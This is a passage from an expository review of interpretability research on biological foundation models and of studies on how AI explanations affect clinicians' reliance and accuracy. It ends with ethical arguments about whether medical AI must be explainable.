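Adams and colleagues studied the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and found that many features each respond to a single protein family. One fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin, but only weakly on similar helices in other proteins. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The features most often represented protein families and certain functions, including metabolic processes, according to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. However, the number of family-specific features depends partly on the tool. Adams and colleagues found more of them when they allowed fewer features to be active at once.

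Simple linear models trained on the features also predicted measured properties, such as the temperature at which a protein melts and where it sits in a cell. The melting and secondary structure tests used proteins whose sequences were at most about 25% identical to those in training, a much harder test than a random split. The linear models did about as well with the features as with ESM-2's full activations, and consistently better in most layers at predicting secondary structure (whether a stretch forms a helix or a strand). Some of the most predictive features matched known causes of the property, and those without a known function may point to undiscovered causes.

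Features can also help to explain why a mutation does harm. In deep mutational scanning, a laboratory makes many versions of a protein, most with a single change, and measures how well each works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compared such measurements with features for concepts such as "ATP binding site". The design had three steps:

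- Train autoencoders on the normal proteins and match their features to annotated functional sites.
- Run each mutated protein through ESM-2 and count the positions where a concept feature falls below its normal level.
- Compare this count with the loss of function that the laboratory measured.

The more positions a mutation silenced, the more function the protein lost. The autoencoders had not used the mutation measurements, so this is evidence at the second level. Five of the assays tested kinases, which are enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. In these assays, the silencing was concentrated in a part called subdomain IX, where biologists already knew that damage severely impairs kinase activity.

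A simpler explanation is that a very unusual mutation disturbs many features at once, whatever they represent. ESM-2's probabilities predict the effects of mutations fairly well without any autoencoder. To show that losing a particular concept matters, researchers would need to compare concept features with an equal number of unlabelled ones that fire just as often. The agreement on subdomain IX is some evidence against the simpler explanation, because general disturbance wouldn't obviously point to the right part of the protein.

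Hou and colleagues used mutation measurements to select the 1,404 features that best predicted the stability of some protein domains, then tested these features on domains with less than 30% sequence identity to the first set. The median correlation with measured stability was 0.61, compared with 0.43 for ESM-2 over the whole dataset. Some of this gain comes from training on stability data. The team also used the features to design more stable domains, but evaluated the designs only on a computer.

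### Changing a predicted structure

Simon and Zou tested whether features in ESM-2 causally affect its predictions, using collagen, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They gave the model a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden position three places later. Strengthening features for the repeating pattern at the glycine also raised the probability of glycine at the hidden position, while strengthening features for glycine in general affected only the edited position. The experiment is convincing because this difference matches what the features were thought to represent, but collagen's repeat is among the simplest protein patterns.

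*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used steering to change a predicted three-dimensional structure. The program ESMFold predicts structures from the activations of the three-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. Altering features in those activations made ESMFold predict a structure with more of its surface exposed to water, while the amino acid sequence stayed the same. This shows that ESMFold uses the features, but not that any protein would take the new shape, because a real protein with the same sequence would be expected to fold as before.

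In *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns*, fixing some features at chosen levels and removing others led a model to generate enzymes that a second model predicted would be more active. That prediction can't replace making the enzymes and measuring their activity.

### Evo 2 and the viruses in bacterial DNA

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained the DNA model Evo 2 on genomes from all domains of life. The model combines attention with other kinds of layer, but autoencoders work on its activations as they do on a pure transformer's. *Interpreting Evo 2*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports features for genes, for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of a gene, and for the helices and sheets of the protein that a gene encodes. The protein features are remarkable because the model's input is only DNA letters. Goodfire scored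 the matches with Simon and Zou's method and called its steering experiments early work.

One of the features fires on prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, tested it on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. It fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired in the wrong places. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the feature scored 0.636, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79. The feature did surprisingly well for a single feature found without labels, but the examples in the original announcement made it look more reliable than it is.

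*LAMBDA* also reports a manual review of 305 regions that classifiers built on various DNA models flagged as prophages but that were missing from the reference data. It classes only 22 as likely prophages and another 92 as possible ones. Many of the rest were other kinds of mobile DNA that resemble prophages. Unlike the Nudix protein, most unexpected detections may not be real gaps in a database.

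Evo 2 has also produced DNA that works in the laboratory. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that 16 of 285 designed viruses multiplied and stopped the growth of the intended bacteria. In mouse stem cells, designed sequences were open and closed to other molecules in nearly the predicted pattern, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95. The designers had fine-tuned Evo 2 for the viruses and guided it with other predictive models for the stem cell sequences. These experiments don't test what any of the model's features means.

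### Geneformer, scGPT and gene regulation

Single-cell models treat a cell as a text whose words are genes. Geneformer, for example, receives a cell's genes ranked by activity. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and of a similar model, scGPT. For 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's, the 20 genes that most activated the feature overlapped with known gene groups more than expected by chance.

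Kendiukhov writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts. This number mostly reflects the size chosen for the autoencoders, because each of the 18 had 4,608 features and nearly all of them became active. Almost half of the features have no annotation.

He then switched off 50 well-annotated features in Geneformer, one at a time. The model's predictions typically changed 2.36 times as much for genes related to the feature's annotation as for other genes, so the features' effects inside the model roughly match their annotations.

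Kendiukhov ran a harder test on a cell model, using data from experiments that had suppressed genes one by one. He asked whether suppressing a transcription factor, a protein that turns other genes up or down, specifically changed the autoencoder features linked to its known targets. It did for only 3 of 48 factors, and for 5 of 48 after he trained the autoencoder on cells from more tissues.

Genes that are active together don't necessarily control one another. Two genes may both be active in dividing cells because a third gene switches them on, and a model that learns only that they are active together will predict the wrong result when someone suppresses one of them. Kendiukhov concludes that the models contain organised information about pathways but little about which genes regulate which. Part of the failure could come from the tests, since lists of a transcription factor's targets are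 incomplete and the factor may do little in the cancer cells used for the experiments. But until a model passes a test like this, biologists shouldn't use its features to decide which gene controls another.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model, on such fragments and on other human DNA, including methylation, the chemical marks that help control genes. Prima Mente built a classifier on the model to detect Alzheimer's disease, using blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the healthy participants were similar in age and sex.

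In 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reported that the two companies could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's last layer with probes. They then used gradients to attribute most of the classifier's performance to nine autoencoder features, all of which correlated strongly with fragment length. The team had expected methylation to dominate because earlier research on Alzheimer's and blood DNA had focused on it.

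They turned this into a hypothesis they could test without Pleiades. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were consistently useful in repeated resamples of the Oxford data. They then tested a logistic regression using these 11 measures on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA.

| What the simple classifier used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
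|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The companies therefore validated only that fragment length carries some information about Alzheimer's in 25 people from a second cohort. The intervals overlap so much that length may not be more informative than methylation. The team also did not alter the nine features to see whether the classifier's output changed, so the explanation of how Pleiades itself works is based on gradients.

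The classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, which the team takes as a sign that it is specific to Alzheimer's. This evidence would be more persuasive if the dataset had also included Alzheimer's patients, because the classifier might fail on samples from another source. Fragment length can also depend on how long a blood tube stands before processing, because white blood cells break open and release long pieces of DNA. The team compared regions within each person, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Goodfire acknowledges that length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and says validation in larger cohorts is under way. GEN, a biotechnology news site, reports that Prima Mente is also running studies that follow people over time.

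This is still the most complete example of the method. The researchers used the explanation to choose which of many possible signals to test first, and they could run that test without trusting the explanation.

### Where each result stands

A dash means that the experiments described above don't address that level.

| Result | Matches known biology | Predicts held-out data | Changes the model when altered | Confirmed in the laboratory |
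|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterPLM features | Yes, up to 143 concepts | New proteins, possibly close relatives | Yes, for glycine repeats | No |
| Features in Adams and colleagues | Yes | Yes, on distantly related proteins | Partly, for family features | No |
| Silenced concept features | Yes | Yes, on mutation measurements | – | Existing assays agree |
| Steering ESMFold | – | – | Yes, the predicted structure | No |
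| Evo 2's prophage feature | Yes | Unevenly, on 80 genomes | – | No |
| Geneformer features | Yes, 52.4% | Rarely, for 3 of 48 regulators | Yes | – |
| Fragment length in Pleiades | Partly | Weakly, in 25 people | – | No |

The last column is the emptiest because laboratory work is slow and most of these features describe things biologists already knew. Establishing a new mechanism would require an experiment designed to test the feature's prediction. In the MIT News article, Gujral also describes this kind of discovery as something for the future, "when the models get a lot more powerful".

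### Copied labels and shared ancestors

A feature can be faithful to the model and match a database label that is biologically wrong. Experiments cover only a small fraction of known proteins, so databases often copy a label from a studied protein to others with similar sequences. ESM-2 also represents similar sequences in similar ways. Suppose a laboratory has studied one protein and a database has copied its label to 99 related proteins. A feature that fires on all 100 gets a perfect score, but that score rests on one experiment and would be the same if the original label were wrong.

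Evolution creates a similar problem even when every label is right. Related proteins inherit many of the same amino acids, whether or not they need them. The melting temperatures that Adams and colleagues used came from 13 species. If one of these lives in hot springs, a feature that recognises its proteins will predict high melting temperatures without detecting anything that makes a protein stable. Removing similar sequences from the test set won't necessarily help, because quite different proteins from one species can share traits, such as containing more of certain amino acids. The probe that detected the hospital instead of pneumonia had the same fault. DNA models also have access to plenty of information about species and ancestry, and Goodfire has studied how Evo 2 represents the tree of life.

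Researchers can test whether a feature detects a protein's function or its ancestry by comparing its activity across proteins. The reviewers of *InterPLM* asked whether features for binding sites change in related proteins that have lost the function. A feature that stays just as active in them is probably detecting the family. A feature for the function should also be active in proteins that evolved the same function from a different ancestor. If a feature passes both tests, a laboratory can make one version of the protein with the amino acids where the feature is active replaced, make another with an equal number replaced elsewhere, and test whether each version still works.

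## What explanations do for doctors and patients

A biologist can test an explanation in the laboratory, but researchers who want to know whether an explanation helps doctors make better decisions need an experiment with doctors that includes cases in which the model is wrong.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two rates that Schemmer and colleagues proposed:

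relative AI reliance = wrong answers changed to the model's right answer / all wrong answers for which the model was right

relative self-reliance = right answers kept despite the model's wrong answer / all right answers for which the model was wrong

Both rates would be 100% for an ideal user.

Suppose a doctor and a model disagree on 100 cases, and the model is right in 60 and the doctor in 40. Without an explanation, the doctor accepts half of the model's right advice and half of its wrong advice. An explanation that is only persuasive raises acceptance to 70% for both. An explanation that helps the doctor tell right advice from wrong raises acceptance to 70% for right advice and lowers it to 30% for wrong advice.

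| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50 |
| Persuasive explanation | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 54 |
| Discriminating explanation | 42 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 70 |

With the persuasive explanation, the doctor changes their mind in 20 more cases but gets only four more right. Telling the doctor to trust the model more would have worked just as well. If the doctor and the model had each been right in 50 cases, the persuasive explanation would have added no right answers.

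Automation bias means accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

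### The 2023 trial of a biased model

An explanation might protect against this by showing that the model has made a mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), using image-based explanations, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and assessed them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, the team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

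Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions from a standard model, shown with explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over their baseline. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not prevent the drop. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a later study of chest X-rays found that explanations of individual predictions led radiologists and other doctors to trust the AI more quickly, whether or not it was right.

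These results don't carry over directly to language models. A heatmap shows which patch of lung an image model used as evidence, but not why that patch suggests pneumonia rather than heart failure. A language model gives reasons that a doctor can compare with the patient's record, so the doctor might catch a wrong diagnosis by noticing that the model misread a blood result. But a language model can also produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis, which a heatmap can't do.

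### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats of advice from GPT-4. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to one of the formats or to no advice, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with scans. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct.

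| Advice | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | +2.5 points | 65% for the first | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

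Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors. Radiologists who read the reasoning did follow wrong advice less often than those who got the ranked list, but about as often as those who got a single diagnosis with little explanation. Part of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its steps and on 15 when it didn't.

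Spitzer and colleagues also ran an analysis restricted to cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Accuracy was then 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this restriction removes the cases in which the advice made the most difference. In a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, the reasoning still had an advantage. The benefit may therefore be real, but there is little evidence that it comes from catching errors. Written reasoning may also misdescribe what produced the answer, which this experiment didn't test.

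*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* is less encouraging. Physicians made a diagnosis, reconsidered it after seeing a model's answer, and reconsidered it again after seeing the model's chain of thought. When the answer was biased, their diagnoses usually stayed the same or got worse, and the chain of thought didn't help. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the confidence intervals for the odds ratios run from about 6 to several thousand. The study also counted unchanged diagnoses together with worse ones, so it is hard to tell whether physicians were misled or just got no help.

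### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

To study citations, Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a dermatology assistant that retrieves passages from medical sources and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own answer.

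Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and spoiled 23 right ones. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance was 64.6%, but both depended heavily on what the physicians thought of the citations:

| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer to CORA's right one | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
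| Kept a right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

This seems similar to the persuasive explanation in the example above. Physicians accepted CORA's advice more often when it appeared to be supported, whether the advice was right or wrong. They had good reason to consider apparent support, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer, and the physicians didn't reliably notice when this was the case.

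The experiment doesn't show that the citations caused the acceptance. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already believed the answer might have judged the passages more generously. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the quality of the citations, that no group saw answers without them, and that the result for wrong advice is based on only 48 decisions. Some of the improvement could also have come from thinking about the question twice.

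In the same data, physicians missed more right answers by distrusting CORA than by trusting it. They failed to adopt its right answer 61 times when they were wrong, and switched to its wrong answer 17 times when they were right. Accepting all of CORA's answers would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, higher than the physicians achieved by choosing which to accept. This doesn't justify blind acceptance, because the questions came from the 45.5% of the benchmark for which the system had rated its own sources as sufficient, and patients' cases aren't selected this way.

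### Lay people and family doctors

Patients usually lack the medical training to check an explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. Participants received advice from an image classifier, which was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Each participant was randomly assigned one type of explanation. The written explanations came from GPT-4V, a language model. It had to justify the classifier's prediction, so its explanations didn't record how the classifier had reached that prediction.

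| Explanation shown with the prediction | Change in accuracy overall | When the classifier was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations did the most harm when the classifier was wrong, but they had the best overall result because it was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, advice with a written explanation would lower overall accuracy once the classifier was right less than about 61% of the time. According to the researchers in Zewe's report for MIT News, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. People who used the written explanations were also more confident in their wrong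 answers.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without help, their first guess was right 11.5% of the time. Predictions alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and written explanations by 17.7, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy, which the team attributes to the physicians' expertise.

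Another reason is that accuracy can't fall far from 11.5%, because physicians who would have missed a diagnosis anyway can't do worse on it. The team also compared the physicians with medical students on the same task and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning that they got cases right only when the AI did. But this label also fits someone who ignores the AI and can't diagnose the few cases it got wrong. Expertise probably helps, as it did among the mammogram readers, but this experiment is weak evidence for that.

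It may also matter whether a doctor sees the AI's advice before or after forming an opinion. Final accuracy was the same either way, but among physicians who got written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved accuracy only if they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis.

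### Marks on a brain scan

One of the clearer benefits of explanations comes from marks on medical images. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 125 participants looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. In separate sessions, each participant read every scan without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus marks on the scan. The marks made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding.

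The trial has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives its main figures. Fifty of the participants were radiologists, and the AI was right 80% of the time. Correct advice with marks multiplied the odds of a correct reading by 1.84 compared with no AI, which would raise a reader's accuracy from 80% to 88%. That figure excludes cases where the AI was wrong, and it doesn't separate the effect of the marks from that of the prediction. Readings were 1.8 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

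As with CORA, rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. The marks probably helped because a reader could easily check the advice by looking for blood at the marked spot. A written argument for diagnosing a rare blood disease takes much longer to check and may require knowledge the reader lacks.

Explanations of an AI's predictions don't always clearly improve doctors' accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when regions of the scan were also highlighted. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, explanations did raise dermatologists'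 balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on other lesions) by 2.8 percentage points compared with an AI that gave none.

### What people prefer and what helps them

Many studies ask clinicians which explanation they like or trust instead of measuring their decisions. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, for example, compared acceptance of advice, trust, satisfaction and usability among 63 surgeons and physicians. Higher acceptance is an improvement only if the extra advice clinicians accept is correct.

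Health professionals' trust in medical AI can depend little on its stated accuracy. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) had 275 Spanish health professionals rate their trust in 16 imaginary AI systems. Explainability raised trust about six times as much as stated accuracy did (effects of 0.63 and 0.10), and a familiar interface had the largest effect, at 0.71. The size of the accuracy effect depends on how far apart the stated accuracies were, and ratings of imaginary systems may not predict behaviour. Still, the results suggest that a vendor could gain more trust by adding explanations than by making the model more accurate.

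Clinicians often say they want help with the next step. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, another interview study, clinicians saw less need for an explanation when an alert concerned bed planning than when it concerned a diagnosis easily confused with another. Some thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. These samples are small, but they suggest that clinicians would often not read a detailed account of how the model works.

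Patients may want different explanations than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have led to a different result. Counterfactual explanations also did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction in an experiment with 118 non-experts, described in the systematic review. Participants in both studies rated the explanations, and these ratings don't show that the explanations improved their choices.

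Several experiments measured more than one outcome, and the results often differed between outcomes. The radiologists found GPT-4's three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy varied with the format. The primary care physicians became significantly more confident only with heatmaps or written explanations, yet predictions alone improved their accuracy the most. With written explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08), which could help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion.

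Doctors can also feel that they understand a model when they don't. To test this, researchers could change a patient's details and ask the doctor to predict how the model's advice would change. An explanation that helped doctors predict correctly might well make the model less popular. If it showed that a recommendation depended on the name of the intensive care unit, as in the earlier pneumonia example, doctors ought to trust the model less and would probably make better decisions.

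Patients seem to rely on doctors to do this checking. A Gallup poll found that patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than providers assumed, as long as a human oversaw it (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). That oversight protects patients only to the extent that doctors catch the model's mistakes.

### Trials that could show a benefit to patients

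The experiments with clinicians described here used exam questions, written cases or stored images, so no patient's treatment depended on the result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists who used a language model made fewer errors overall. They reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that excludes any they missed. Because the trial compared doctors with and without the model, it can't show what the model's explanations add.

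To isolate the effect of an explanation, a study needs to give every group the same advice. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, recommends comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. Uncertainty needs its own comparison because few studies have tested its effect separately. In the skin experiments, for instance, even the group without explanations saw the classifier's confidence. The review also recommends recording how often clinicians override the model and what happens when they disagree with it.

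Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with citations that support the answer, citations that only match its topic, citations that contradict it, or no citations. A placebo would also be useful, such as an explanation of the same length that fits any patient. If it worked as well as the real explanation, the benefit would come from persuasion or from the pause to read it.

The final test would be a hospital trial that randomly assigns wards to use the same model with or without explanations, then compares missed diagnoses, delays in treatment, complications and deaths. The trial would have to be large, because an explanation can affect patients only in the minority of cases where it changes what the doctor does. If explanations lowered the rate of serious errors from 10% to 9%, a trial that randomized patients individually would need about 13,500 in each group to have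 an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomizing by ward would require more, because patients on the same ward resemble one another.

Researchers can't deliberately give wrong advice about real patients, so a hospital trial would reveal little about rare but dangerous mistakes. They can plant such mistakes more safely in simulated consultations. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* gave physicians suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, and it also found signs of over-reliance. Before paying for explanations, a hospital would want a simulation showing that its doctors catch more of the model's errors and a ward trial showing that its patients do better.

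## Whether medical AI must be explainable: the argument and the law

Even if explanations don't improve doctors' decisions, doctors may still owe them to patients. The usual ethical case for requiring them has three premises:

1. Clinicians must be able to justify a decision to the patient it affects.
2. To justify a decision, they have to give reasons for it.
3. If a model's advice shaped the decision, they can give those reasons only if they know how the model reached its advice.

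It would follow that clinicians shouldn't rely on a model whose workings nobody can explain.

### What a doctor owes the patient

Few people dispute that doctors have a duty to justify their decisions. A patient can't give informed consent to an operation without knowing why the surgeon recommends it and what the alternatives are. Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to follow them, even without understanding how they work. They think following such systems conflicts with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together.

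A doctor can give very different kinds of reasons for the same advice. A doctor who advises a patient to stop a drug might say that her kidneys are failing and the drug will build up in her blood, or that a test with a good record indicates that she should stop. Doctors give the second kind of reason whenever they rely on a lab result without knowing the chemistry behind it. But a good record doesn't help a patient judge whether the advice fits what she cares about. If a model recommends chemotherapy because the treatment is likely to extend her life, but she would rather avoid months of nausea, her doctor needs to know which outcome the model was built to improve. The developer can state that without explaining how the network works.

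The weakest premise is that doctors need insight into the model to have reasons for following its advice. A doctor who has checked the advice against the blood results and the guideline doesn't need that insight, as the earlier kidney example showed. Insight matters more when the doctor can't check the advice. If a model estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year at 40% and no doctor can see why, the doctor has to rely on the model's record or on an account of how it reached that figure. The argument therefore supports requiring either advice that doctors can check or good grounds for trusting the model, which could be its record rather than insight into its workings.

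### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a well-tested record can be enough to justify using a medical AI that no one can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium for decades without being sure why it stabilises mood. They have also harmed patients by trusting explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, until trials showed the theory was wrong. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than those who did not.

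London adds that doctors' judgement is partly opaque too, because they often can't say how they weigh a patient's age against her other illnesses. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" if it means accepting less accurate ones. If a black box detects 90 of 100 cancers and a readable model detects 85, choosing the readable model means missing five more cancers. He still wants regulators to limit each system to specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, both on varied data and in trials against usual care.

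One of London's examples also reveals a difficulty. A neural network that predicted death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care and the extra treatment had lowered their risk of death. London points out that the prediction was correct for patients who receive usual care. Using it to decide who can safely go home would be a mistake, because that is a different task and needs its own test.

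But testing the network on more records from the same hospitals would have made it look better, since those patients had received the same care. Researchers noticed the danger because they had also built a model from readable rules, one of which linked asthma to lower risk. A trial could have revealed the problem too, perhaps after some patients had died. So explanations are useful even to someone who trusts testing above all, because they can suggest what to test.

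### A fixed drug and an open-ended model

A drug trial tests a fixed substance for a named condition, whereas a language model answers whatever people ask, may answer the same question differently the next time, and changes when its developer updates it. Mesinovic and colleagues note that regulators already struggle with medical software that changes after approval, and they expect the same trouble with language models.

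If testers check 300 answers and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below 1%, but only for questions like the ones they sampled. A sample with few questions about pregnant women gives little evidence of how often advice for them is seriously wrong.

This objection leaves London's argument intact for a model with one tested task, such as reading retinal scans, but it means the argument can't justify using a general chatbot for whatever medical question comes up. Requiring explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because a model's written reasons are as open-ended as its answers and may omit what caused those answers, as the tests with planted hints showed. For an untested question, a doctor is better off with an answer she can check against the patient's record and a reliable source.

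Mesinovic and colleagues propose stricter requirements for riskier uses. Discharge summaries would need only basic traceability, while decision support would need step-by-step reasons checked against guidelines. Autonomous triage would need "full transparency", auditability and regulatory approval. The requirements for the lower levels are sensible, but nobody can yet provide full transparency for a large language model. Taken literally, the proposal would forbid autonomous triage by such a model even if trials showed that it saved lives.

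### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, also writing in 2019, argued that developers should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions where a readable model does as well. For example, a model that predicts hospital readmission could be a scorecard that gives two points for a hospital stay in the past six months, one for heart failure and one for living alone, with a table that converts the total into a risk. A nurse can work out the risk by hand, and the scorecard explains the prediction faithfully because it is the model itself.

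Rudin contrasts this with building a black box and then adding a simpler model to explain it. If the two models always agreed, a hospital could discard the black box and use the simpler model instead. If they agree for 90% of patients, the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten. Even when they agree, they may rely on different information.

Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and she argues that a simple one is likely to be among them. Where this is true, London's objection doesn't apply, because doctors can use the readable model without losing diagnostic accuracy. Testing both kinds of model on the same patients can show whether it is true, and Rudin suggested requiring developers of black boxes to report how well readable alternatives perform.

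Her case is strongest when the task is to predict one number from a table of lab results and diagnoses. It is much weaker for free text, because no existing scorecard can read a patient's notes and write an answer. The *ShifaMind* experiments also showed how much performance a model can lose when its diagnoses have to pass through named concepts. A hospital could still follow her advice in part by having a language model extract facts from the notes, a clinician check them, and a scorecard calculate the risk.

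### The "false hope" argument and its replies

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope to anyone who wants assurance about a single decision. When a heatmap marks part of an X-ray, the model may have responded to cloudy lung, the edge of the heart or a texture that no doctor would notice. Doctors tend to assume the model used the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation instead, including on patients from other hospitals. They think explanation methods can still help developers and auditors find faults across many cases.

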